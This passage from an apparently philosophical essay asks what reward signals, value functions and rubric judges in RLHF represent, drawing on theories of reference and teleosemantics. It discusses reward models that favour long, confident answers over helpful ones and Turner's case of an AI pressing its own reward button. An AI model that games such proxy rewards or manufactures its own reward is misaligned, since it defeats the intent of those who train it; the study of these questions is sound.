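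The evidence on whether networks converge is mixed. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used captioned pictures to test whether vision models and language models treat the same items as similar. Agreement was greater for more capable language models, but it reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a system to translate one model's numerical representations of texts into another's without any matched examples. The translations had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the originals, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. This would hardly be possible unless the two models arranged texts in similar ways. However, they might do so because they learned from similar collections of web text rather than because the world has natural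 divisions.

Other recent work casts doubt on this convergence. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues compared networks that produce the same picture. Some had evolved through an open-ended process in which people selected images they liked, and others had been trained in the usual way, by gradual adjustment. The evolved networks had orderly parts that corresponded to features of the picture, while the conventionally trained ones represented those features in a tangled way. So identical output does not guarantee similar concepts, at least in these very small networks. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that common measures of similarity rise with network size even when the networks have no real similarity. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent global convergence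 disappeared, but the same items still tended to be nearest neighbours in different networks.

These studies are fair evidence that networks share some of their structure, but weak evidence about evaluative concepts, which none of them set out to test. Even complete convergence would not break the tie, because a network with every natural abstraction would have concepts of helpfulness, human approval and length, and its score could depend on any of them. The Schroeters raise the same objection to magnetism.

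### Charity towards a misbehaving system

Radical interpretation can credit a badly behaved system with the right concept, but only if its mind has the right structure. The assistant that always gives the longer and more confident answer could have either of two structures. In the first, it has inferred from its training that such answers serve users best, and it would change its mind if shown that they waste people's time. This version resembles Sally, and the best interpretation is that it has a concept of a better answer but false beliefs about which answers are better. In the second, length and confidence raise its value signal directly, and no evidence could alter this. This version resembles Suzy, and its signal does not determinately stand for being better. Both versions could give identical answers in all 1,000 pairs.

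Williams's theory requires an interpretation to fit all of a system's dispositions first, and uses charity only to choose between interpretations that agree about behaviour in every situation, like those in the bubble argument. This makes it less generous than it might seem. Suppose an assistant helps people to repair their boilers. A charitable interpreter could say that it wants the boilers to work, and a suspicious one that it only wants users to write "thank you". There is a good reason to want a working boiler and not much of one to want thanks, so the theory appears to favour the charitable interpretation. But if the assistant would accept thanks for a boiler that it knew was still broken, that interpretation fits its dispositions badly.

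The theory's assumptions are harder to meet. A reward model on its own does not blame anyone, and what it experiences or does is unclear. One could describe its input as a string of symbols or as advice to a worried parent, and its output as a number or as a recommendation. Williams's derivation starts from such descriptions, and different choices may lead to different concepts.

The derivation also assumes that moral reasons apply to every agent, whatever it wants. Williams notes that Boyd and Peter Railton think instead that these reasons depend on aims deeply rooted in human nature. If they are right, an adjusted derivation still works for anyone with the relevant aims, even if their moral opinions are very different. But it would not cover a trained system that lacked those aims, and whether a system has them may be what its engineers want to know.

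### Ku's attempt to compute an interpretation

June Ku, a philosopher and programmer, has tried to write a theory of this kind as a computer program. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* assumes an AI with unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including the human brains in it. The program is supposed to work out what those people value, so that the AI can adopt the result as its goal.

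The program first looks for the decision algorithm that a brain implements, meaning a set of beliefs, preferences and rules for changing them. The algorithm must have the same structure as the brain's causal processes. Among matching algorithms, the program favours those that summarize the brain's behaviour most briefly and those that make the person most rational.

The program then has to determine what the states of this algorithm are about. Ku starts with sense data, which refer only to their own occurrence, and builds everything else from logical or causal combinations of them. A thought about a dog might be, very roughly, a thought about the cause of certain sensations. This supplies the content of experience, which Williams takes for granted. The program might also avoid some of Lewis's bubbles, because it favors short summaries, and an interpretation that stops at an arbitrary boundary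 is longer because it has to specify that boundary.

A further stage finds what people would value if they reasoned well. Ku proposes to simulate many ways a person's brain might continue from its present state and to combine the resulting values. A continuation gets more weight if it results from the person's own standards for revising her values, and less if it results from noise or bias. The program also penalizes continuations that turn her into somebody else, because the aim is to find out what she herself would conclude.

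A reader of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* objected that a system's internal role cannot fix what its goals are about. A thermostat's metal spring opens and closes a switch, and the same mechanism works to warm a room if the switch controls a heater and to cool it if the switch controls an air conditioner. Ku replies that a simple device like this refers only to its own states. A system refers to outside things when its reasoning is best explained by thoughts about the causes of its sensations. The reader then asked for whom this explanation is best, since a being that could predict every particle in a brain would not need to appeal to beliefs and desires to explain it. Ku can reply that the program includes its own standard for the best explanation, brevity together with charity, but that standard is itself a philosophical choice that the code doesn't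 justify.

The program also faces practical obstacles. One of its measures is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, which no algorithm can compute in general. Ku suggests a finite approximation and believes the rest is computable in principle, though it would take an impractical amount of time. At one stage, about 42 per cent of the procedures had automated tests, mostly for easy cases. A reader of *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* pointed out that the method for combining several people's values only ranked outcomes, so it could not compare a middling outcome with an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed that this needed changing.

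Ku's program interprets human brains, but one could apply its first stages to a trained network. One of its unrealistic assumptions would be easier to satisfy, since engineers can inspect every connection in a network. They would still lack the unlimited computing power the program requires, and a complete model of the world the network deals with. To apply the program to the reward model, they would also have to decide whether a system that only scores text has anything like beliefs and preferences.

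### Can a theory of reference settle what is right?

If a theory could establish which property "right" refers to, it might seem to settle which acts are right. Hambly and Yeo, in *Against Metasemantics-First Moral Epistemology*, set out the argument for Boyd's theory:

1. "Right" refers to whatever property regulates its use.
2. Some descriptive property regulates its use, for example satisfying as many desires as possible.
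3. So "this act is right" is true if and only if the act satisfies as many desires as possible.
4. So an act is right if and only if it satisfies as many desires as possible.

Hambly and Yeo argue on three grounds that the premises give us no new reason to believe the conclusion. They do not claim that the premises are false or that the steps are invalid.

People who use moral words are strongly disposed to check whether a property matters morally before they accept that it makes acts right. They might do this by considering examples or by asking directly whether the property is important. A theory of reference should respect this disposition because it is part of how people use the words. The argument omits this check, so the same study of moral language that supports its first premise also gives us reason to distrust the argument.

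Circularity is another problem. We usually judge a theory of reference by whether it makes obvious statements true, such as that giving to charity is right. This assumes that the statements are true, so the theory cannot then provide independent support for them. Hambly and Yeo compare this to a zoo visitor who sees what look like zebras, concludes that they are zebras, and infers that they are not mules painted with stripes. The animals' appearance supports the conclusion that they are zebras only if she already has reason to rule out painted mules.

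The argument also doesn't need Boyd's theory, because any moral judgements that support the theory support the moral conclusion directly, and would do so even if the theory were false. For comparison, if someone kicks a ball between two white posts, we might infer that he has scored a goal and therefore that a football match is going on. But the kick is evidence of a match even if the referee disallows the goal.

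The last two objections are weaker when the theory's support doesn't come from moral judgements. Someone might accept a causal theory because it works for "water" and for names, and Hambly and Yeo allow that only theories tested against moral judgements are open to the charge of circularity. Obvious judgements also don't always support the conclusion as well as Hambly and Yeo claim. "Giving to charity is right" fits many rival properties, and a theory of reference was supposed to choose between them in the disputed cases. The objection about checking still applies, as Sinhababu's astronaut shows. He can learn what has regulated his word "right" and still not know whether to push a man off a bridge.

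The three problems affect other theories to different degrees. A version of Jackson's theory that uses current folk morality faces all three. If it uses mature folk morality instead, the debate that produces that morality may include the required check and avoid the circularity, but the detour remains. Williams's derivation, which Hambly and Yeo do not discuss, runs in the opposite direction, from a moral premise to a conclusion about reference. It implies that Sally's concept denotes wrongness, but finding out whether Kant or the utilitarians are right about wrongness still requires moral argument.

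One might reply that we cannot check our moral judgements until we know what they are about. The Schroeters compare this to assessing a darts player without knowing whether she is aiming at the hexagon or the oval on the wall. Hambly and Yeo answer that if the shapes overlap and most of her darts land in the overlap, she is throwing well whichever she is aiming at. Similarly, a reward model that scores the marked answer lower in many of the 930 pairs where helpfulness and confident length agree is unreliable by either standard. For the other 70 pairs, the engineers have to judge which answers are better. If they instead decided that the score is about "better answers", found that length and confidence regulate it, and concluded that longer and more confident answers are better, they would make the mistake that Hambly and Yeo describe.

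## What a reward or value signal represents

A person who judges one answer worse than another can use that single judgement to choose the better answer, learn from having given the worse one, and criticise a colleague who still gives it. Engineers who train a system with RLHF divide these tasks among several parts.

### How training divides up one judgement

| What a human judgement does | What does it in a system trained with RLHF |
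|---|---|
| Ranks finished answers | The reward model |
| Changes what one does next time | The reward signal, through the training rule |
| Estimates midway how well things are going | The value function |
| Settles what to do now | The policy |
| Condemns someone who chose badly | Usually nothing |

No single part of the system plays the whole normative role, so Referential Normativity could apply only to the system as a whole, and only if its parts together guide choice and criticism as a human judgement does.

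Companies usually deploy only the policy, so the network that ranked answers in training is often absent when the system answers a customer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares using a score to update a model's weights, to select among its outputs and to revise persistent text such as a prompt. If a company generates ten answers and shows the customer the one with the highest score, the score determines the choice without changing the language model's weights.

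The policy may contain evaluations of its own. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) uses a classifier to predict from a language model's internal states whether the model's reasoning will lead to the correct answer. The classifier predicts only correctness, and its success doesn't show that the model uses this information when generating text.

Some values may not take the form of a signal. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz describes Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and became an atheist. She no longer believes in separating meat from dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" Aronowitz argues that Masha still values aspects of her former life, because dividing up her options this way affects what she eats. Similarly, a language model that almost never asks users what they mean gives the reward model few such replies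 to score. Its preference for answering without asking lies in which replies the policy generates and isn't represented by any number.

### Why the value function passes the question on

The value function looks like a promising place to start, because a single equation states its role:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)].

Here s is the current situation, r is the next reward, and s′ is the next situation. E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

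A learner can approach such values by correcting its own predictions. Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese, which brings a reward of 1. The learner computes the error

δ = [r + γV(s′)] − V(s)

and adds some fraction of it to V(s). If the sound and the situation after the cheese both had a value of 0, the error is 1, so the value of the sound goes up.

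This procedure works whatever the rewards are for. Let V(s) be the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … starting from s, where the rewards are bounded and γ is less than 1. Separating the first reward from the rest gives the equation above.

Suppose that an assistant is about to finish an answer, and is equally likely to add a short, accurate ending or a padded one. There is no reward before the ending, and γ is 0.9. Two possible reward functions give these results:

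| | Reward for helpfulness | Reward for length |
|---|---|---|
| Short ending | 10 | 2 |
| Padded ending | 4 | 8 |
| Value one step before the end | 7 | 5 |
| Value two steps before the end | 6.3 | 4.5 |

Both sets of values satisfy the equation exactly. Its role makes the value function an estimate of future reward, and gives that estimate a clear standard of accuracy. But whether it is an estimate of future helpfulness or future length depends on the reward. (Working backwards from behaviour to the reward is a separate problem, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour.)

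### Reward as the target

The standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describes reinforcement learning as learning how to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". De Font-Reaulx (paul_dfr online) calls this the constitutive interpretation, under which the signal itself is what is valuable.

The textbook's phrase could define success or describe what a system tries to achieve. Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, distinguishes two roles of a reward function, which are defining optimal behaviour and describing the evaluative feedback an agent receives. A system could get such feedback and fall short of the optimum without pursuing reward at all. *Two notions of a goal* draws a related distinction between target states, which an agent's actions aim to bring about, and success metrics, which represent how valuable a state is. For example, eating an ice cream might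 be a target state, and the value conveyed by the resulting brain signal might be a success metric.

De Font-Reaulx argues against the idea that what people ultimately value is an innate reward signal that responds to things such as food, sex and injury. If it were, the best human life might consist of pressing a button that produced the signal, and science and love would matter only as ways of getting more of it. People also treat compulsive scrolling through bad news as a problem and can resist it on reflection, which is hard to explain if they are only after the signal.

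### Reward as a cause

Alex Turner rejects the constitutive interpretation for most trained systems in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner argues that reward makes the computations that led to it more likely to occur again, whether or not they are about reward. When someone bites into a pizza, the taste strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". If she rarely thought about reward on the way, she becomes more disposed to seek pizza but not reward.

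Turner also imagines a person who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The AI later discovers what the button does. If the AI pressed the button itself, it would strengthen its disposition to press buttons and so become less likely to tidy up. Since its decisions come from routines for dealing with rubbish, Turner sees no reason why it would press the button.

Turner argues that training can favour systems that get a lot of reward without specifically favouring systems that want it. In Turner's example, a system gets a reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object. Selecting for reward then selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Evolution likewise selected for genetic fitness, but people care about other things too.

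Given this answer, we can't infer from selection that a system desires reward, but we can't infer that it desires the goal either. What it comes to desire depends on which computations occur during training and get strengthened, and that depends on the starting network. A language model trained on text about RLHF may already represent graders and scores before its first reward. Turner acknowledges that the essay does not analyse pretrained language models, and also allows that training on many different tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, might reinforce thinking about reward, since reward is common to all of them.

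Mathematical results show that certain learning algorithms converge to the policy that maximizes reward under some conditions, but Turner objects that these conditions are unrealistic. Under them, a person would cross the world to take an extremely rewarding drug, because the drug's value would spread backwards to every situation from which she could reach it. A real learner avoids this by never trying the drug. Turner later limited the essay's scope to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment, including common RLHF algorithms.

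The fact that reward changes the system is not enough to establish Turner's conclusion that reward does not express how good an outcome is. Light on the retina also changes the brain, and it still provides evidence about how far away things are.

### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx builds on this comparison with sight. A signal from the eye updates an estimate of distance, not of the signal itself. In the same way, a reward signal updates an estimate of what de Font-Reaulx calls basic value, the quantity that a mind represents and tries to get more of.

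The proposal is meant to solve a puzzle about human motivation. Whatever plays the role of reward in us should be simple enough to come from innate signals, yet also be something we pursue for its own sake. Identifying reward with the achievement of acquired goals, such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish, would meet the second demand but lead to a regress, because people presumably learn to have such goals, and that learning would already need a target. De Font-Reaulx avoids the regress by distinguishing the signal we learn from and basic value, which is the target of the learning.

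The formal model has four parts:

1. A hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of doing a in situation s and ending up in s′.
2. The agent cannot observe θ, but after each step it receives an observation o, which has the probability P(o | s, a, s′, θ).
3. The agent has a degree of belief in each possible θ and updates it by Bayes' rule.
4. Its value estimate is the average of the values that the different θs imply, weighted by those degrees of belief.

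Let θ* be the true parameter. If the agent's model is well specified and the evidence isn't systematically misleading, its beliefs concentrate on θ* and its estimate converges to the correct values. The ordinary model of reinforcement learning is a special case in which the agent observes basic value directly.

An agent can also manage without Bayes' rule by using the observation as the reward in the mouse's learning rule. For a learner that stores a separate value for each situation and meets the usual conditions for convergence, it is enough that

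E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ*(s, a, s′).

The signal may be noisy, but on average it must equal the basic value of the step just taken. Suppose basic value is healthy eating, and that lentils are worth 8 and a doughnut 2. A signal that is either 6 or 10 for lentils, with equal probability, averages 8, so the estimate for lentils approaches 8. A signal that measures sugar might be 1 for lentils and 9 for the doughnut. The estimates then approach 1 and 9, and more meals reinforce the wrong ranking.

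The thousand rated pairs contain the same kind of failure, because the rater's 30 mistakes all favour fluency. Collecting more marks on pairs like those 30 strengthens the wrong ranking. If she had instead made mistakes at random in 3 per cent of comparisons, more marks would still show that the more helpful answer was usually better. A Bayesian learner given information about her bias could correct for it, but standard reward-model training doesn't include that information.

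The evidential view also explains why a rational agent might refuse to manufacture its own reward. Doing so would be like looking at an optical illusion to make an object seem nearer. John Wentworth and David Lorell defend a similar account of human values in *Reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values*. A reader raises the case of a sadist who feels good whenever he hurts somebody but does not endorse hurting people and avoids it. The reader suggests that hurting people is still one of the sadist's values, outweighed by his others. An evidentialist could say instead that the sadist has discounted the pleasure as misleading evidence, but this assumes that there is something the pleasure misrepresents.

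De Font-Reaulx answers the same question by saying that basic value is a functional quantity, namely whatever regulates motivation in proportion to its size. We could completely explain the psychology of someone who tries to maximize holiness, even if nothing in the world is holy. Whether anything makes that person's value estimates accurate is a separate question.

This answer makes evidentialism compatible with many views about value, but neither it nor the convergence condition determines which candidate property the signal tracks. For any signal, we can define a quantity that equals the signal's average after each step, which makes the signal unbiased evidence of that quantity. The sugar signal, for example, is excellent evidence of sugar, and it counts as misleading only if something has already made health the target. In his dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, de Font-Reaulx suggests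 that evolution has probably tuned human minds to interpret such signals in ways that steer us towards what is good for us. A history of selection might therefore determine the target, which the formal model assumes.

### Flies, specks and the history of a signal

Several theories of mental content rely on a history of selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, they usually take a thing's function to be what selection favoured it for. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function. A heart that fails to pump still has that function. Similarly, a representation whose function is to occur only under certain conditions can be mistaken by occurring under others.

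Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. It gets that function when evolution or learning recruits it to control behaviour because it indicates something useful. For Ruth Millikan, what a state represents depends on its consumer, the system that uses it. The state represents whatever has to be true for the consumer to use it successfully in the way that explains the consumer's survival.

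The usual test case is a frog that shoots out its tongue when a small dark object moves across its field of vision. In the frog's natural environment, these objects are often flies. The frog's internal state could mean that there is a small dark moving object, that there is a fly, or that there is food. All three help explain how the frog's ancestors survived, because detecting small dark moving objects let them catch flies, which they ate.

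Karen Neander argues that the frog's state represents a speck, because that is what the frog can detect, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has not malfunctioned. Millikan's theory favours the fly or the food, because the tongue's movement is useful only if it brings in a meal. Suppose that 80 of every 100 specks are flies. If the state means "speck", it is true all 100 times but useless to the frog in 20 of them, whereas if it means "fly", it is false those 20 times but gives the frog a chance to eat whenever it is true.

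Both approaches can lead to strange results. Neander's reason for choosing specks over flies as the content also seems to favour the pattern of light on the frog's retina over the speck. Neander objects to Millikan with the example of a male hoverfly chasing a female. The male's ancestors produced descendants from such chases only when the female was fertile and survived long enough to lay eggs. If the content includes every condition of success, the male misrepresents any infertile female he chases.

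Reinforcement learning does not settle which of several properties a state represents. In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) objects to Dretske that such learning responds only to how closely features of the environment correlate with rewards. A state that guides a bird's feeding might correlate with houseflies, flies, prey and dark specks to different degrees. Requiring perfect correlation would rule out most of these candidates, but it would also imply, implausibly, that the bird never made a mistake while learning.

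### What gradient training selects for

Networks don't reproduce, and gradient descent adjusts one set of weights instead of choosing among many. Some philosophers nevertheless accept learning as a kind of selection, and Justin Garson argues that it is enough if a process retains some things rather than others. In that broad sense, training selects weights that reduce the loss. The history of a successful score in the thousand rated pairs then runs as follows:

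1. An answer is helpful, long and confident.
2. The rater judges it better than the other answer and marks it.
3. The network gives it the higher score.
4. The score agrees with the mark, so the loss is low and training preserves the weights responsible.

Helpfulness and the rater's approval occur together in 970 of these histories. On Neander's approach, the score would represent whatever features of the text trigger it, perhaps length and a lack of cautious phrases. On an approach like Millikan's, it would represent whatever makes the score useful to its consumer.

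If the value signal's function is to reduce the loss, the rater's approval is a better candidate than helpfulness for what the signal represents, as it was by Boyd's test. A high score for a helpful answer reduces the loss only if the rater approved of that answer, whereas a fly feeds the frog whether or not anyone recognizes it.

But a company may also select at a later stage. Suppose it trains five reward models, uses each to train an assistant, and keeps the reward model whose assistant solves the most customer problems. The company then uses that reward model partly because it led to helpful answers. On a consumer-based theory, this strengthens the case that its score represents helpfulness, in which case the 30 mistakes it learned would be misrepresentations. If the company had instead kept the reward model whose assistant customers rated highest, there would be a stronger case that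 the score represents customers' approval. The scores of two identical networks could therefore represent different properties because the companies selected the networks differently.

Buckner offers a forward-looking alternative, on which a representation is about whatever the agent tends to track better as it learns from its prediction errors. For a value function, this would probably be the reward model's future score, since the error δ measures failures to predict that score. A frozen reward model corrects no errors, so it would have no content of this kind. However, Buckner's theory concerns whole agents that learn flexibly, so it doesn't apply straightforwardly to either case.

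### Bergman's case for several contents

Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, argues that the frog's state may have no unique content. Philosophers have debated what the state represents for decades without agreeing on which answer a good theory should give, but nobody thinks it represents distant helicopters. On Bergman's account, the history of selection narrows the candidates to a limited range, and nothing narrows them further.

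Bergman compares this with vagueness. There may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald, but the word "bald" is still useful, and it would be wrong to apply it to someone with a full head of hair. On the version he prefers, the frog's state has several contents at once, each expressing a real norm that comes from the state's history. The dispute over which norm to call *the* content is then only verbal.

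In *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (2024), Bergman checks whether such a state can still do what we expect of a representation. It can be mistaken in one respect and correct in another. It can make sense of the frog's behaviour, since snapping is reasonable whether there is a speck or an insect, and it can carry information about both. A critic may object that truth doesn't come in respects or degrees. Bergman replies that a representation's correctness need not be truth, though he admits that how people ascribe truth to sentences then needs some explanation.

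This view has a practical appeal for reward models. When the score favours a fluent answer that contains an error, engineers can say that the score is correct about the rater's judgement and incorrect about helpfulness, which gives them more information than a single verdict would.

It rarely matters to the frog whether its signal represents specks or flies, because the two usually occur together where it lives. But training a policy on a score can separate the candidate properties, since a policy rewarded for padding will produce long answers that are less often helpful. Bergman's account can describe each norm that the score then violates, but engineers must still decide which norm to train for, as they would even if the content were perfectly determinate.

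### "More of this!"

Bergman's earlier paper sets aside desires and other states that direct behaviour rather than describe the world, and a reward might be such a state. Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward have a theory of this kind about valence, the good or bad aspect of pleasures, pains and moods. They hold that a pleasant experience contains the command "more of me!" and an unpleasant one "less of me!" Carruthers (2023) discusses their theory in *On Valence* and argues that valence instead represents adaptive value, roughly what has been good or bad for survival and reproduction.

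His main argument is that the command is superfluous. Valence carries information about adaptive value, which explains why creatures came to use it in learning and choice. It must therefore represent value on the usual theories of content, including selection-based ones, and that representation is enough to explain its role in decisions. He adds that neuroscientists find valence mostly outside the brain areas one would expect to carry out commands. The command theory also makes a wrong prediction about attention. The command "less of me!" should make people look away from a gruesome accident, but they find it hard to do so.

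In RLHF, the command theory is more plausible for the reward signal than for the reward model. The reward model is a separate network that can score an answer even when there is no policy to train, so its output looks more like an assessment. When engineers use the same number to update a policy, it directly makes an answer more or less likely, without the step of deliberation found in Carruthers's account of animals and people. The number could be what Millikan calls a "pushmi-pullyu" representation, which both describes and directs.

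If the reward signal is purely a command, it can be unwise but not inaccurate, so the 30 mistaken marks result in bad instructions rather than false representations. But the "this" in "more of this!" could still refer to the exact words of the answer, its helpfulness, or its length and confidence. The update makes the exact words more likely and also affects similar answers, and which answers count as similar depends on the network. The properties that a score might represent are therefore also the properties that a reward might command.

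### Whether there is one reward function

Engineers normally give a system a single reward function, even if they build it by adding several scores. Butlin doubts that humans have one. He defines a person's reward function as her innate disposition to treat things as having certain values for the purpose of learning. Food and injury would have values from the start, whereas she has to learn to value ice cream or books.

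The boundary between agent and environment is a problem for this definition. In the standard model, rewards reach the learner from outside, but a human brain has to generate its own rewards from what it perceives. The learner then seems to be a smaller agent inside the person, and direct stimulation of the brain could give that agent a highly rewarding life. It is also unclear whether pleasure is the reward, a signal of it, or one kind of reward among others. People appear to have several systems for learning values, and if these use different reward functions, the person has no single reward function. She may have none at all if reinforcement learning is a poor model of human choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also challenges the assumption that reward functions can represent human preferences.

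These doubts affect one of the candidate properties in the rated pairs, "judged better by the rater". It still describes every marked answer, but her judgements may not reflect any single quantity. She may mark one answer because she enjoys its style and another because she has checked its facts. The Bradley–Terry model still fits one number to each answer.

A trained policy could be just as divided, even if engineers used only one reward function. It might have learned from some rewards to check facts and from others to sound confident. Whatever tracks accuracy in the first habit might not influence the second. Asking which property the policy's value signal tracks would then wrongly assume that the policy has a single value signal.

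## Moral words in language models and rubrics

A company can give the rater's job to a second language model, called a judge, along with a rubric, which is a written list of standards that a good answer should meet. Rubrics as Rewards, a training method from 2025, works in this way. Each training question has its own criteria, each criterion has a weight, and the judge decides which criteria an answer meets. In one version of the method, the reward is

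Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and mᵢ is 1 if the judge marks that criterion as met and 0 if it does not. Reinforcement learning then makes answers with high rewards more likely.

Suppose a parent asks how to treat a wasp sting, and the rubric requires an answer to be harmless (weight 5), accurate (3) and easy to follow (2). An answer that the judge marks as harmless and accurate but hard to follow gets a reward of 0.8, while one marked as accurate and easy to follow but not harmless gets 0.5.

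People who write rubrics use "harmless" as an ordinary English word. Ouyang and colleagues, quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026), say that a harmless model should not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people or the environment. It is less clear whether the word keeps this meaning when the judge outputs it, and whether the reward is then also about harmlessness.

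### Borrowed reference

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a model's words could refer to things in the world even if the model has only ever processed text. They imagine a student, Luke, who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Peano, which falsely credits him with proving that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts this to a friend. Gödel proved it, but, as with "Thales", the mistake does not change whom the name refers to, so Luke's message is a false statement about Peano. It is about Peano because Luke got the name from people whose use of it goes back to him. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not be about anybody, because it would have no such link to Peano.

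Putnam similarly argued that when people who cannot tell an elm from a beech use the word "beech", they still refer to beeches, because they leave it to experts to say which trees those are. Tyler Burge extended the idea to the contents of thoughts. In his best-known example, a patient believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only the joints, so he has a false belief about arthritis, even though he does not fully understand what it is.

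A language model learns from text written by people whose words already refer to things. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's lack of contact with the world does not in itself prevent its words from referring too. They compare the model with an imagined person, Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and communicates only through a screen. If Izzy learned to write sensible messages, most people would accept that his words referred to things outside the chamber. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to a linguistic community as a human speaker does.

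The argument is more persuasive for "Peano" than for "harmless". People let botanists decide what counts as a beech, but they are less willing to let specialists decide what counts as harming them. Speakers also apply "harmless" on different grounds, as when a toxicologist uses it to describe a substance and a libel lawyer uses it to describe a remark. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some words may have indeterminate reference in a model trained on text from many communities, though they think this is also true of people to a lesser degree. A judge can't inherit a more definite reference for "harmless" than the word has among human speakers, and philosophers still disagree about what gives moral words any definite reference.

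According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an inherited link to human language may not be enough for reference unless the model has also acquired functions that involve the world. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, attributes a similar condition to Coelho Mollo and Millière, who hold that a model's internal states must carry information about the world and have a selection history that gives them the function of doing so. Mandelkern and Linzen report that Patrick Butlin thinks chatbots can meet the conditions for reference but bare language models cannot.

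On this view, whether the judge represents harmlessness depends on how engineers came to use it. Training a model to predict text gives it a function that concerns words. If a company chose its judge based on how well the verdicts protect users from harm, that would strengthen the case that the judge represents harmlessness. Choosing a reward model by its results could likewise strengthen the case that it represents helpfulness.

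### The objection from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack such intentions. In their example, Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what the object is and would naturally take her to mean the sports equipment. Most people would still say that her statement was false, so her intention must help determine what "bat" means here.

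Borrowing a name also seems to require an intention. Kripke pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it for the emperor. To keep a name's reference, a speaker must intend to use it as others do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that this intention may be implicit, as it is in children, but they deny that a language model has even an implicit one. They argue that a model processes numerical codes for fragments of text, and that "bat" has the same code whether it means the animal or the equipment.

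That last point is true only of the input. As Stone and Stojnić explain, modern language models compute a further representation of each fragment from the words around it, so the two uses of "bat" can soon have different representations inside the network. This removes one reason for thinking that the model could not intend anything, though it doesn't show that it does.

Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions, but argue that words can have meaning without them. In one of their examples, a doctor means to remind his child about a school test but mistakenly sends the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a nurse, who then tests a patient at four. She can fairly say that she followed the written instruction, although the doctor did not intend to give her one. Similarly, a speaker who wants to say "tennis racket" may slip and say "tennis bat", using the word "bat"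 without intending to. On their account, which word someone has produced depends on which item the language system selected and on that item's history, going back to the people who coined it. They think a language model's output can meet similar conditions.

These cases show that a word can have a meaning its user did not intend on that occasion. They are weaker evidence that words can have meaning when their producer has no intentions at all, because the doctor and the clumsy tennis player both intend to speak English. Kripke's condition seems to require this general intention, so the dispute depends on whether a causal history could give words meaning without it.

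Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language called English*, which has the same sentences as English but wildly different meanings. A model trained on the same strings of text in English* would probably end up with the same weights and outputs. They take this to show that the model is not sensitive to whether its words can be understood, although some defenders of its meaningfulness claim that it is. But a causal theorist can accept the example and still hold that the model's words refer. Two networks with the same weights might refer to different things because their training texts came from different communities, much as "water" refers to XYZ on Twin Earth and to H2O on Earth.

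A judge depends less on this argument than a chatbot does. The person who writes the rubric has intentions, and engineers can decide that the output 1 will mean "this criterion is met". A judge's marks could get their meaning from this convention, just as a railway station sign can report a delay without any intentions of its own because its designers set it up to do so. The comparison is limited because engineers design how the sign detects a delay, while the way a judge arrives at "harmless" is mostly a product of training.

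### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, avoid the problem of reference by arguing that meaning comes mainly from how concepts relate to one another. In their example, nobody has considered everything the term "postage stamp" might apply to, since a stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or exist only online. People understand the term because they know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery. Text contains many clues to such relations, so a model could learn them by predicting words. Piantadosi and Hill cite research in which a model trained on text reproduced much of the structure of human colour space without having seen a colour.

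Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that this kind of structure fits too many things. A model may follow the rules for "and", but an electronic AND gate has the same structure, and its two states may stand for true and false or merely for high and low voltage. They conclude that the rules give "and" its logical meaning only if the symbols it connects already express something that can be true or false.

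The objection is stronger against a few isolated rules than against a model's whole vocabulary, since a wiring diagram contains nothing that behaves like "payment" or "letter". But extra connections between words may only reduce the number of possible interpretations, as they did for Jackson's network of moral terms. Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that these connections leave exactly one interpretation. They treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role, one that matters for some concepts and not others.

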